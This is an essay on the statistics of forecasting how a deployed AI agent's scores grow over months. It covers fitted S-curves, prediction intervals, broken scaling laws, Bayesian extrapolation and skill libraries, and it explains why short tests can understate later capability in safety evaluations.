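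Most of the *EdgeBench* curves look safe by that standard because their fitted midpoints come so early, but the midpoint depends on the ceiling. GPT-5.5 passes its midpoint within the first hour if the ceiling is 60, but not until about hour 14, after the test has ended, if the ceiling is 100 (own calculation). The evaluator therefore cannot use the midpoint to check the ceiling. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) has a similar problem. It fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons for successive models, with the stated aim of estimating the inflection point rather than forecasting accurately, but the inflection point is one of the quantities hardest to estimate from incomplete data.

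Measurements past the midpoint don't always determine the ceiling either. Sandberg and colleagues constructed curves that are identical up to the inflection point and then approach different ceilings. An evaluator can infer the second half of an S-curve from the first only if the curve is symmetric, and neither the Weibull nor the log-Gompertz is. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated epidemics in a population of two groups with different immunity and incubation periods. Two quite different versions produced the same case counts for 18 days and then diverged sharply. An agent's scores could behave similarly. If they rise within hours on easy tasks but only after weeks on hard ones, the early average mostly reflects the easy tasks, and the first few days of scores wouldn't show how much the hard ones will eventually add.

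The errors also tend to be in the unsafe direction. According to *Forecasting*, fitted S-curves level off as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, which often biases them towards a low ceiling. In one of Sandberg and colleagues' simulations, the true ceiling was 1 and the evaluator had five noisy measurements from before the inflection point. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88. When the evaluator knew the true growth rate, the average improved to 1.04, but the standard deviation rose from 0.14 to 0.19. As a rule of thumb, Sandberg and colleagues treat a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth will slow abruptly. A developer who presents such an estimate as the most an agent could achieve contradicts this rule by treating it as an upper bound.

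Short forecasts can still succeed. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* found that the quantities driving a simulated epidemic take a particularly long time to learn, even when the model already forecasts the near future fairly well. *Classical Mathematical Models for Description and Prediction of Experimental Tumor Growth* explains that different parameter values can produce the same curve over a limited time span, so they predict equally well. This is probably why the *EdgeBench* forecasts from hour 6.5 to hour 12 worked. Their success is compatible with widely different ceilings.

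### The prediction interval for a straight line

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability, if the model's assumptions hold. For a straight line fitted by ordinary least squares, there is an exact formula. The interval extends above and below the line by

half-width = t* × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Sxx)

- s is the typical distance of the measurements from the fitted line.
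- t* converts s into a range with the chosen probability. For 95% and six measurements it is 2.78, and with many measurements it approaches 1.96.
- The 1 under the root represents the scatter of the future measurement itself. Without it, the formula gives the uncertainty of the line but not of a new score.
- 1/n represents uncertainty about the line's overall height, which shrinks as the number of measurements, n, grows.
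- The last term represents uncertainty about the slope. x₀ is the time of the forecast and x̄ the average time of the measurements, so the term grows with the square of the distance between them. Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the measurement times from their average. Measurements that are more spread out make it larger and pin down the slope better.

The formula works with x as either hours or the logarithm of hours, but the choice greatly changes the width of the interval. With six measurements, at 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 hours, the interval at 2,160 hours is about 3.5 times as wide as at 12 hours in log time, and about 208 times as wide in raw time (own calculations). For a 72-hour test with measurements every 12 hours, the interval at 2,160 hours is about 2.5 times as wide as at 72 hours in log time, and about 34 times as wide in raw time.

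The interval is narrower in log time because of the assumption that every doubling of time adds the same number of points, not because the data are better. On that assumption, 90 days is only seven and a half doublings of a 12-hour test. For GPT-5.5 this is clearly better than assuming a straight line in raw hours, which would put its score at about 2,400 out of 100 by day 90 (own calculation), but it is still an assumption. ByteDance's researchers derive logarithmic time from the idea that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching an agent has to do. They note that other time scales may suit environments with fixed delays, daily data updates or deadlines, and many workplaces have all three.

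For GPT-5.5's six scores, s is 0.37 points. The 95% interval at 12 hours is the fitted value plus or minus 1.2 points. At 2,160 hours (90 days), it is 82 plus or minus 4.2, or roughly 78 to 87, and uncertainty about the slope accounts for 93% of its squared width (own calculations). The interval omits uncertainty about the shape of the curve. The log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 60 fits the same scores more closely and forecasts 59 at 90 days, about 19 points below the bottom of the interval.

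### What the interval leaves out

The formula measures how far random scatter could have tilted the line. It assumes that the true relationship is a straight line in the chosen units of time, so the interval above does not allow for a curve that levels off. An evaluator can calculate similar intervals for a log-sigmoid by approximation or simulation, but these depend on the log-sigmoid being the right curve. Sandberg and colleagues call the result of restricting a forecast to one convenient family of curves "spurious certainty".

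The formula also treats the measurements as independent, but scores from one run are correlated. An agent that finds a good approach in its second hour will have higher scores at every later measurement, and a best-so-far score carries every earlier success forward. If the errors in six scores had pairwise correlations of 0.8, the six scores would contain as much information about the overall level as 1.2 independent scores (own calculation). Measuring every minute instead of every two hours would greatly increase n and narrow the calculated interval, but add little information.

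Correlation also makes s misleadingly small. A lucky run may produce a smooth curve well above what the agent usually achieves. Its scores would lie close to the line fitted to them, so their scatter would not show that the whole run was unusual.

The developer's claim is also about a different run from the one tested. The deployed agent will meet other tasks in another order, make different early mistakes and store different notes. Small differences in growth rate can then add up over months. On the straight-line fit, GPT-5.5 gains about 4.5 points with each doubling of time. If that gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point per doubling, the scores of runs that were level at hour 12 would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points by hour 2,160, seven and a half doublings later. A 95% range would then be about 15 points either side of the average, even if the average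 were known exactly (own calculation).

Growth rates also vary by task and model. Zheng and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 performed similarly at first on *EdgeBench*'s formal mathematics tasks but later diverged. In their AutoLab data on system optimisation, three models made at least 91% of their total observed gains in the first 60% of the allowed time, while GLM-5.2 made only 71.5%. A growth rate from one model, or averaged over many kinds of work, could therefore be badly wrong for a particular agent learning to break into networks.

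The number of deployed agents matters too. Even with a correct 95% interval, each agent has a 2.5% chance of ending up above the interval's upper limit, so with 100 separately learning copies, the developer should expect two or three above it (own calculation). If a single capable copy could cause serious harm, the relevant forecast is for the most capable of the hundred.

Finally, the formula has no term for a break in the trend after the last measurement. If the agent acquires a new tool in week five, the interval calculated from the first three days no longer applies.

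### Accounting for runs, tasks and competing formulas

Mixed-effects growth models deal with differences between runs directly. Instead of fitting one curve to all the scores, the evaluator assumes that each run has its own version of the curve:

Sᵢ(t) = f(t; θ + bᵢ) + error

Here f is the chosen formula, such as a log-sigmoid. θ contains the average ceiling, midpoint and steepness (the "fixed effects"), and bᵢ contains run i's departures from those averages (the "random effects"). The statistical model estimates the averages and how much runs vary around them. To forecast a new run, the evaluator repeatedly draws a new b from the estimated distribution and calculates the resulting curve, so the forecast range includes the possibility that the deployed agent learns unusually fast. Separate random effects can represent differences between tasks and between models, and the error term can allow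 for correlation between neighbouring measurements.

The approach needs enough runs to estimate how much runs vary. *EdgeBench* has three per model and task, which is few for any single task but useful across 134 of them. The published curves that Zheng and colleagues reanalysed are averages over the repeated runs, so researchers outside ByteDance cannot tell from them when each run improved. Only five models have full results, which is too few to learn much about the fastest-learning model an evaluator might meet. If the developer has made only one 72-hour run, the data cannot show how much runs vary.

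Pooling information across AI models doesn't always improve the central forecast. Zheng and colleagues tried a version of their method in which each model had its own adjustments, pulled towards a curve shared by all of them. Its average error was 2.66 points, slightly worse than the 2.52 for separate curves. The main reason to use a mixed-effects model for a 90-day claim is to get a more realistic range.

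Resampling whole runs is simpler and requires fewer assumptions about how runs differ. Thousands of times, the evaluator draws runs at random from those available, allowing repeats, then refits the curve and records the forecast. The spread of the forecasts indicates how much the forecast depends on which runs happened to occur. The evaluator keeps each run whole because resampling individual scores would destroy the correlation between scores from the same run and make the forecasts look too certain. With only one run, every draw is the same, so the calculated spread is zero.

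Evaluators can resample at several levels. METR resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. The resulting intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, and METR's analyst considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that change came from five research engineering tasks. A developer with a few dozen intrusion tasks should expect similar sensitivity to a few tasks.

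Neither method helps if the formula is wrong, since each refits the same formula every time. An evaluator can instead fit several formulas and combine their forecasts, giving more weight to those that better predict held-out scores. For GPT-5.5, weighting the Weibull, the log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 60 and the straight line equally gives an average of 65 at day 90 (own calculation). The range of 54 to 82 is more useful than the average because it shows that one plausible formula forecasts a much higher score than the others. Weighting by fit over the first 12 hours would reduce the influence of the straight line but give the S-curves nearly equal weights.

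For an inability argument, the highest forecast among the formulas the evidence hasn't excluded is a better guide than the average forecast. Sandberg and colleagues report that Modis proposed a similar precaution for a single S-curve, which is to fit it several times with different weights on the data and keep the fit with the highest ceiling. But combining formulas covers only those on the evaluator's list. All the curves compared here grow more and more slowly in raw time after their early phase, so no weighting of them can produce a late acceleration. Bayesian models that allow for breaks can represent one, but they require further assumptions about how often breaks occur.

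### Why a high R² doesn't help

R² is calculated only from measurements taken during the test. All four curves in the table above have an R² over 0.99, but their forecasts for day 90 range from 54 to 82. Faranda and colleagues call R² an inappropriate measure for models of this kind, because many formulas that fit smooth data very well would not make credible predictions.

A high R² for an average over hundreds of runs also doesn't show whether some runs stalled while others kept improving, or whether neighbouring scores are correlated.

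R² is more informative when an evaluator calculates it on scores left out of the fit. Zheng and colleagues did this for the final part of their runs and obtained an average of 0.844 across ten categories, while ByteDance's researchers report 0.997 or more for curves fitted to the full 12 hours. The two figures measure different things, because Zheng and colleagues predicted scores for separate categories of tasks instead of one overall average. Their typical error ranged from 0.57 points in the best category to 4.08 in the worst. They forecast only a few hours ahead at most, with an extrapolation ratio of less than two.

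## What if the curve breaks after the test has ended?

The developer's agent hardly improved on the third day of its test. Its scores may have been settling at a level they would keep for 90 days, or pausing before much faster growth. The curves and intervals described so far don't account for the second possibility, a break after the last measurement. Researchers who use small training runs to forecast larger ones have the same problem, and their work shows that a sharp enough break is almost undetectable in the measurements before it.

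### Straight segments with bends between them

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. Plotted with both axes logarithmic, it is a straight line. A neural network's error often falls this way as developers add training data or computation, but many of these lines change slope along the way. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, adapted a formula from astrophysics that describes such a curve as several straight segments with smooth bends between them:

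y = a + b x^(−c₀) × ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Here y is the error and x is whatever grows, such as the amount of training data. The error never falls below a, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the slope of the first segment. The product has one factor for each break. Break i is located at dᵢ and changes the slope by cᵢ, so after one break the error falls with an exponent of c₀ + c₁. The bend is sharper when fᵢ is smaller. When x is well below dᵢ, the factor for that break is close to 1 and barely affects the curve.

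The log-sigmoid curve from *EdgeBench* is a special case of this formula. Setting a = 0, c₀ = −β, d₁ = t_mid, c₁ = β and f₁ = 1/β gives exactly the same S-shape, with y as a score instead of an error (own calculation). An evaluator who fits a log-sigmoid therefore assumes that the curve has only one break, a gradual one that bends growth towards a ceiling.

With enough segments, the formula can follow any smooth curve, so a close fit is not evidence for it. To test its forecasts, Caballero and colleagues fitted it and four simpler formulas to results from smaller training sets, then predicted the results for larger ones. The segmented formula gave the most accurate forecast on 69% of the image classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the next best formula led on 14% and 10%. Some of its forecasts were poor, and the researchers suspect that in those cases the fitted data ended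 near or before a break.

Breaks can slow progress as well as speed it up. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a language model's error falls with an exponent of about 0.21 at first and only about 0.03 later. Breaks where slow growth becomes fast threaten an inability argument.

### A break on day 30, seen from day 3

In a hypothetical example, an agent's error rate on a set of intrusion tasks follows the formula, with x in days, a = 0, b = 1 and c₀ = 0.1. The evaluator measures it from day 1 to day 3. The curve breaks on day 30 with c₁ = 0.9, which raises the exponent from 0.1 to 1. Each doubling of deployment age cuts the error rate by 7% before the break and by half well after it. The table compares curves with no break, a sharp break and a gradual break (own calculations).

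| Curve | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Sharp break (f = 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Gradual break (f = 1) | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

With the sharp break, the agent succeeds on 76% of the tasks at day 90 (an error rate of 0.24), while extrapolating from the first three days predicts 36% (an error rate of 0.64). If the dangerous level were a 50% success rate, the agent would reach it on about day 43, but the developer's extrapolation would put it at day 1,024 (own calculations).

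More careful measurement would not have helped, because on day 3 the coming break changes the error rate by about one part in 100 billion, too little for any realistic number of test runs to detect. Extending the test to day 21 would help little, since by then the curve is only 0.25% below the extrapolation. The gap does not reach 1% until day 24 (own calculations).

The gradual break is different because the bend begins long before day 30. By day 3 it has already lowered the error rate by about 8%, so an evaluator could in principle detect it. In practice this would be harder than detecting an ordinary 8% change, because the evaluator doesn't know what the error rate would have been without the bend. A straight line through the day 1 and day 3 values on logarithmic axes includes most of the effect and differs from the true curve by at most 0.7% between those days. Detecting a deviation that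 small, at about twice the standard error, would take roughly 10,000 independent graded attempts at each measurement. An evaluator who missed it and extended the line would forecast an error rate of 0.49 at day 90, when the true value would be 0.18 (own calculations).

Small deviations of this kind are still worth looking for. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, recommends inspecting the residuals, the differences between the measurements and the fitted curve. If they follow a pattern instead of scattering randomly, the formula may be missing a change of regime. Random residuals are less informative, because with the sharp break described above, they would stay random until the fourth week.

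The way evaluators score tasks can also make a break look sharper than the underlying change. If an intrusion takes ten steps and the agent must get every one right, increasing its success rate per step from 50% to 90% raises its overall success rate from 0.1% to 35% (own calculation). Scoring each completed step would show the improvement much earlier. This is a good reason to give partial credit in safety tests, but according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularity in how performance grows with training scale without eliminating it.

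### The limit on predictability

Caballero and colleagues demonstrated the limit by training a small language-model-style network to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples. At each size, they averaged more than 1,000 training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. The curve broke sharply at about 415 examples, after which performance improved much faster. The formula forecast the rest of the curve accurately only when it was fitted to data that included some runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break.

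To check whether noise was the cause, they repeated the forecast with perfectly smooth points generated from the fitted formula, which imitates averaging over an unlimited number of training runs. The forecast then needed points up to at least 415 examples, almost exactly where the break was. Removing the noise reduced the amount of data needed beyond the break, but did not make it possible to forecast the break well before reaching it.

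They conclude that if a curve breaks sharply enough and far enough beyond the last measurement, there is currently no way to forecast what comes after the break. Repeating the earlier measurements doesn't change this. Averaging more runs gives a more precise estimate of the curve over the measured range, but a curve with the break and one without it have practically the same values there, so even a perfect estimate fits both.

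*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same lead author, extends the formula to several quantities that vary at once, such as model size and training time. The paper tests it on a puzzle in which a network is given 40 binary digits and has to learn a rule that depends on only four of them. The network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps and then improves. The extended formula forecast this well, but it still requires some of the fitted points to lie close enough to each break.

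In the extended formula, the location of a break in one quantity can depend on the others. For example, a larger network might reach the same break after fewer training steps. If agents behave similarly, an evaluator could try to make a late break occur during the test, perhaps by using a stronger model or giving the agent denser feedback than it will get in deployment. This test would be indirect and would miss any break that depends on elapsed time itself.

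### Forecasts that allow for breaks

A Bayesian forecast considers many possible curves, whereas a fitted formula gives one best curve. It begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each curve before any data arrive. It then gives more weight to the curves that match the measurements, and the spread of the weighted curves shows the uncertainty. The forecast can account for breaks if the prior includes curves that have them.

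Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, point out that a flat stretch of data, like the developer's third day, may mean that the curve has levelled off or that it is about to fall sharply. Their method trains a neural network on 1.6 million simulated curves. Some have no break, some fall throughout but have one to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again. The network learns to assign probabilities to the later values of a curve from its early part. It can then produce a range of forecasts for a real curve in a single step.

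The researchers tested the network on five collections of real curves. The table compares the network's typical error with that of a single best fit of Caballero and colleagues' formula. It shows the published logarithmic errors as approximate percentages and combines two of the language collections. In "double descent", a network's error falls, rises for a while and then falls again as the network grows or gets more data.

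| Real curves | Number | Single best fit | Network trained on simulated curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 72 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Language tasks and small language models | 44 | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Larger collection of language-model training runs | 192 | 10.0% | 2.7% |
| Double descent | 16 | 4.7% | 3.4% |

On the 192 training runs, the single best fit also did worse than a simpler formula without breaks, which had an error of 4.1%. Flexibility evidently reduces accuracy when there is limited data for locating the breaks. The trained network, which accounts for many possibilities at once, was more accurate on average in all four rows.

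The single fit also gives no range, so readers cannot tell when its prediction is uncertain. Lee and colleagues therefore compared the network's uncertainty estimates with those of other Bayesian methods by checking how often the true values fell within ranges of a stated probability. The network did best on three of the four groups of curves, but one other method did better on image classification. The network's ranges were still far from reliable. By the paper's definition, its calibration scores correspond to typical gaps of 23 to 34 percentage points between stated and actual frequencies (own calculation).

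The main problem for the developer is how Lee and colleagues trained their network. When a simulated curve fell throughout but had breaks, they always cut it off after the last break. The network was therefore trained to recognise breaks that had already happened, but never to forecast a new one on a steadily falling curve. The researchers thought such breaks were too hard to predict, because almost anything could happen, and expected that including them would make the forecasts too uncertain to be useful. The network did learn to predict a turn when a curve was rising, because in the researchers' experience such curves eventually fall again.

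In the one case they describe as a failure, the network was given only the first falling stretch of a double descent curve and did not anticipate the rise that followed. It would face the same kind of problem with an agent whose error rate declines steadily until day 3. Because the method includes breaks, its forecast for day 90 would appear to cover all the uncertainty, but it would leave out the kind of break that matters most to the developer.

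### What carries over from training to deployment

These results all come from machine learning experiments in which the horizontal axis is usually training data, model size or training time. The argument about identifiability (whether one possible curve can be distinguished from another using the data) also applies to deployment age, because it doesn't depend on what the axis measures. If two growth curves agree for 72 hours and differ at day 90, we can't tell them apart from 72 hours of scores, whether the cause is more training or a fuller skill library.

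Some of the curves Caballero and colleagues fitted more closely resemble an agent in use. One shows how the error of a fixed-size language model changes as the collection of text it can search grows. Another shows how well a program plays the board game Hex as it gets more computation per move, with its training unchanged. The formula extrapolated both well. But the text collection didn't consist of the model's own notes, and the game program didn't learn between moves, so neither curve shows what happens when an agent builds on its own experience.

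Each point in the addition experiment was an average over separately trained networks, whereas successive points in an accumulation run come from the same agent and are correlated. An evaluator who wants independent evidence about breaks therefore has to repeat the whole run.

Training results are a poor guide to how often agents' growth curves will break. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed how models' results on 46 tasks changed as their pretraining improved. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance jumped, got worse, changed direction, fluctuated widely or showed no trend. This is good evidence that irregular growth is common in training, but it doesn't mean that 61% of agents' growth curves will break, because many of the irregular tasks showed something other than a break and each plot compared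 different models.

Lourie and colleagues also found that irregularity depends on the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, performance changed direction in one set of experiments and improved smoothly in another that differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range, while the other covered a wider range and found one. If the frequency of breaks can change between two studies of the same task, a developer cannot assume the same frequency for a different kind of growth.

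### Where a prior for agents could come from

Lee and colleagues adjusted their simulated curves by hand until they looked like real curves from various fields. Doing the same for agents would require growth curves that evaluators have followed for weeks or months, not just 72 hours.

*EdgeBench* offers a partial substitute, because some of its single-task curves contain sudden jumps. For example, one agent spent 12 hours reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal and raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0. Between hours 4 and 5, it found better estimates of the masses that produced the signal, which raised one component of the score from 64.2 to 89.0. That component counts for 30% of the score, so this hour accounts for about 7 of the 24 points gained (own calculation).

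Evaluators could count such jumps across all the runs and estimate how often they occur, how large they are, and whether they become rarer with time. These estimates would be a much better starting point than a guess, but they would describe an agent working on one problem for half a day, not one whose accumulated skills begin to unlock others after a month. Under the theory that *EdgeBench* proposes for its smooth average, the S-shape can also fail if the work contains strong bottlenecks or if different tasks reach their midpoints at very different times. Months of varied work could easily involve both.

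Repeated runs would be more informative if breaks come at different times in different runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of small networks on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had practised. At many network sizes, the copies split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, depending only on their random starting conditions. A plot from one random seed could therefore show a sudden breakthrough while a plot from another showed smooth improvement. If breaks in agents' growth are similarly random, some should appear early, and a developer with many short runs might see them.

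How much a developer can conclude from test runs without a break depends on how the risk is spread over time. Suppose ten independent 72-hour runs show no break. If breaks are equally likely in every doubling of deployment age, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a given agent has a break between hour 72 and hour 2,160 is 21%. If breaks are equally likely in every hour, the limit is above 99%. Lowering the limit to 5% would take 47 runs without a break under the first assumption and about 1,700 under the second (own calculations). If every copy has a break at about day 30, because accumulating enough material takes that long, no number of three-day runs would show it.

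### Does this rule out every forecast?

One could object that a sudden change could follow any series of measurements, so if the possibility alone invalidated a forecast, nobody could forecast anything. Lee and colleagues leave out unseen future breaks because of a similar concern. This is reasonable for their purposes, because a company deciding whether to pay for a larger training run needs a forecast that is usually about right and can tolerate an occasional miss.

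The reply is right that a merely conceivable break is no reason to reject a forecast. But people who ignore possible breaks usually have some reason to think they are rare, such as a record of similar forecasts or an understanding of what drives the curve. Pretraining has a partial record of this kind. Using OpenAI's published results, Caballero and colleagues fitted their formula to small training runs and extrapolated accurately to GPT-4, which used more than 100,000 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. That ratio is far larger than the developer's 30, so distance alone doesn't make a forecast hopeless. However, they were predicting average error over a large body of computer code, which tends to change smoothly, and the developer has no comparable record to rely on because none exists for agents' growth over months.

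An inability argument has to cover the unlikely cases in which the agent becomes dangerous, so a method that leaves out those cases to improve its average accuracy is unsuitable. The developer can still use the extrapolated curve, but should present it as a forecast that assumes no break, and estimate the probability of a break separately.

That estimate only needs to cover breaks that come before day 90, speed up growth and carry the agent past the dangerous level. In the example above, a sharp break on day 30 would have to roughly triple the slope for the agent to reach a 50% success rate by day 90, and multiply it by about 18 for the agent to reach 90% (own calculations). A developer can dismiss an eighteenfold change more plausibly than a threefold one, but needs evidence for either judgement of how agents' growth has changed over weeks of use.

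## Can one learned skill unlock others and speed growth up?

An agent that barely improves on its third day could still improve sharply in its second month if its skills depend on one another. Breaking into a network, for example, may require an agent to find a weak point, get in, gain wider permissions, move to other machines and avoid detection. An agent that has learned only four of these skills still scores zero on the whole task. Learning one skill may also make the next quicker to learn, as when an agent writes itself a debugging tool and then repairs later programs faster. Either effect can produce a late jump in scores, but the first can do so even if the agent learns at a steady rate.

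### Five skills and one task

Suppose a task requires five skills and the agent learns each one independently, with a constant chance per day and an average wait of 20 days. Its chance of having a particular skill by day t is 1 − e^(−t/20), and its chance of having all five is (1 − e^(−t/20))^5.

Now suppose that each skill is a prerequisite for the next, so the 20-day wait for one begins only when the agent has learned the one before. With m = t/20, the chance of having all five by day t is

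1 − e^(−m) (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6 + m⁴/24)

The table compares the two cases (own calculations).

| Day | Average share of skills learned, independent | Chance of all five, independent | Average share of skills learned, in sequence | Chance of all five, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0.005% | 3% | 0.00006% |
| 10 | 39% | 0.9% | 10% | 0.02% |
| 30 | 78% | 28% | 30% | 2% |
| 60 | 95% | 77% | 57% | 18% |
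| 90 | 99% | 95% | 78% | 47% |

The average score across the skills follows a smooth curve whether the skills are independent or learned in sequence. With independent skills, the average rises fastest on the first day and then slows, so by day 30 the agent appears to be approaching its ceiling. But its chance of completing the whole task is then rising at nearly its fastest rate, which it reaches on day 32. When the agent has to learn the skills in sequence, the average rises by about one percentage point a day for the first month, and the chance of completing the task rises fastest on day 80 (own calculations).

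Three-day tests of the whole task would almost never succeed. The developer would need about 19,000 runs to expect one success if the skills are independent, and about 1.8 million if they come in sequence (own calculations).

Evaluators can get more out of a short test by supplying some of the missing skills. If they load four of the five into the agent's library beforehand (the first four, if the order matters), the agent has only one left to learn, and its chance of success within three days rises to 14%. Ten such runs would have a 78% chance of at least one success (own calculations). This requires evaluators to know which skills the task needs and to write them in a form the agent can use. An agent that fails the test may still succeed later by a route the evaluators did not think of.

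The 20 days and the number of skills are invented, and the result also depends on assuming that the agent learns each skill independently. If one factor, such as the quality of the feedback, determines when the agent learns all five, some runs will succeed early. In the extreme case where the agent always learns all five together, 14% of three-day runs would succeed. Short tests are therefore least informative when a task combines skills that agents learn for unrelated reasons or in a fixed order.

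### How *EdgeBench* explains its S-shape

In *EdgeBench*, ByteDance's researchers use a theory of how progress leads to more progress to explain why average scores follow a log-sigmoid curve. They treat the score on a task as a collection of small units, such as hidden tests to pass or parts of a proof to complete. Unit i is worth a share μᵢ of the score, and x is the total share the agent has unlocked so far. Unlocked units help with locked ones. A program that runs makes debugging possible, and a proved lemma makes later parts of a proof easier. Kᵢⱼ measures how much unlocking unit j helps the agent unlock unit i.

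The derivation has five steps.

1. Each locked unit receives help from all the unlocked units linked to it. The agent unlocks it at random, at a rate proportional to the total help, and never loses it again.
2. The expected growth of the score is therefore proportional to the sum of μᵢKᵢⱼ over every pair of a locked unit i and an unlocked unit j. This sum measures the help that crosses the frontier between what the agent has done and what it has not.
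3. If help is spread evenly over the task, the sum depends only on how much is unlocked and how much is left, and growth equals βx(1 − x).
4. Up to this point, the theory measures progress against difficulty and not against hours. If each further level of difficulty multiplies the number of links the agent has to search by the same factor, and the agent searches at a constant speed, then the level it reaches grows with the logarithm of time. Growth per unit of log time is then βx(1 − x), and the solution of that equation is the log-sigmoid.
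5. A single task with a few large units still produces jumps, but averaging over many tasks leaves one log-sigmoid, provided that the tasks have similar midpoints and similar speeds.

With the published parameters, this theory does not predict accelerating growth. Growth per hour is βx(1 − x)/t, which falls from the start when the steepness β is 1 or less, and all five fitted curves have a steepness below 1 (own calculation). In the theory's terms, the work gets harder faster than the agent's earlier progress makes it easier. Growth would speed up in ordinary time only if β were above 1, for example because each solved part helped much more with the rest.

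The theory is one possible explanation of the curve, and nobody has measured the links between units. It also assumes that nothing an agent learns on one task helps with another, so it does not address whether a skill learned in the first week of a deployment speeds up work in the eighth.

### Where the assumptions fail

ByteDance's researchers say the core condition of their law is even mixing. A chain of prerequisites violates that condition. If five units have to come in order, only one is available at any time, whatever the agent's score, so growth cannot follow x(1 − x). The researchers warn that bottlenecks, prerequisite chains and weakly connected parts of a task can cause a delayed takeoff, long plateaus or several periods of fast growth.

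A simple example shows how early scores could mislead. Half the points come from easy work with a midpoint of 0.8 hours and a steepness of 0.93, as in the published fit for Opus 4.8, and the other half come from work with a midpoint of 30 days and a steepness of 2. The agent would score 46 points after 12 hours and 50 after 72. A log-sigmoid fitted to those three days would level off close to 50, but the agent would score 95 by day 90 (own calculations).

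The assumption of aligned midpoints matters just as much. An average score of 50% may mean that the agent is halfway through every task, where x(1 − x) is at its maximum and growth is fastest. It may also mean that the agent has finished half the tasks and not started the rest. The theory then predicts no growth, because no task has both learned skills to build on and skills left to unlock. *EdgeBench* gives the general rule that the spread of scores between tasks subtracts from the growth the average would suggest. If speeds also differ, the fitted steepness partly reflects the mix of tasks.

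The ceiling can move too. In the theory, it stands for all the units an agent can reach, and the researchers assume this set stays fixed during the test. They acknowledge that a longer run might open up routes that are too weak to matter at first. An agent that spends three weeks building a reliable simulator could then attempt problems that were out of reach when the evaluator fitted the curve. This mechanism would worry the developer most, because the fitted ceiling would have been correct for the agent on day 3 but too low later.

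### One run in detail

*EdgeBench* gives its most detailed account of how progress builds within a task for the gravitational-wave run, with its jump between hours 4 and 5. The agent, based on GPT-5.5, made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them (12%) raised its best score by at least 0.1 points.

The agent first built a program that the judge could score, then replaced a noisy frequency estimate, which helped raise the score from 42.8 to 47.1. Next it split the mismatch with the published signal into parts that it could search separately. Forty submissions produced seven improvements, and the score reached 52.3 by hour 4. The judge's feedback showed that the motion of the two black holes was the largest remaining gap. Over the next hour, the agent made 17 submissions aimed at that component, and five of them succeeded, raising the total to 59.7. The agent then left this part alone and corrected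 the signal at one detector, which brought the total to 66.9 by about hour 11.5.

Later steps relied on earlier ones, since without a working program the agent would have had no component scores to use in deciding where to look. But growth did not keep accelerating. The agent gained about 1.7 points per hour between hours 1 and 4, 7.4 points in the next hour, and 1.1 per hour after that (own calculation). The size of the burst also depends on how heavily that one component counts toward the score. The judge gave partial credit throughout, so the run is an example of uneven progress rather than of a score stuck at zero until the agent learned a final skill.

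### Do growing skill libraries accelerate?

Skill libraries should be a good place to look for acceleration, since they are meant to let an agent build on what it has already learned. An early example is Voyager, a Minecraft agent whose stored programs can become parts of larger ones. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), which builds on Voyager, one component chooses the next task based on the agent's surroundings and inventory, another writes the code, and a third checks the result.

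Minecraft also has a chain of prerequisites, because a player needs wooden tools to obtain stone, stone tools to obtain iron, and iron tools to obtain diamond. *Voyager* (2023) reports that its agent found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the comparison agents, and was the only one to reach the diamond level. It reached the wooden level 15.3 times as fast as the comparison agents, but the stone level only 8.5 times as fast and the iron level 6.4 times as fast. If its lead came from skills that increasingly helped one another, one might expect the lead to widen at each level. The skill library helped but wasn't essential, since Voyager completed 11 of 12 attempts at unfamiliar tasks without it. These figures describe a 2023 system and are no guide to what current agents can do, but they show that a growing library and a chain of prerequisites don't automatically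 produce acceleration.

*Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked a library of skills through several rounds of learning. Its agent starts with five basic skills, such as web search. When the agent gets a question wrong, the software identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites it, or creates a new one if the old skill fails too often. The library grew to 41 skills on GAIA, a benchmark of practical research questions, and to 235 on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test across eight subject areas. On the 788 practice questions from the exam, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 54.5% over three further rounds, with a smaller gain each round.

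Zhou and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to coverage. Each skill handles a set of similar questions. Early skills handle questions that no other skill covers, but later ones mostly fill small gaps, so on this view growth has to slow as the library fills.

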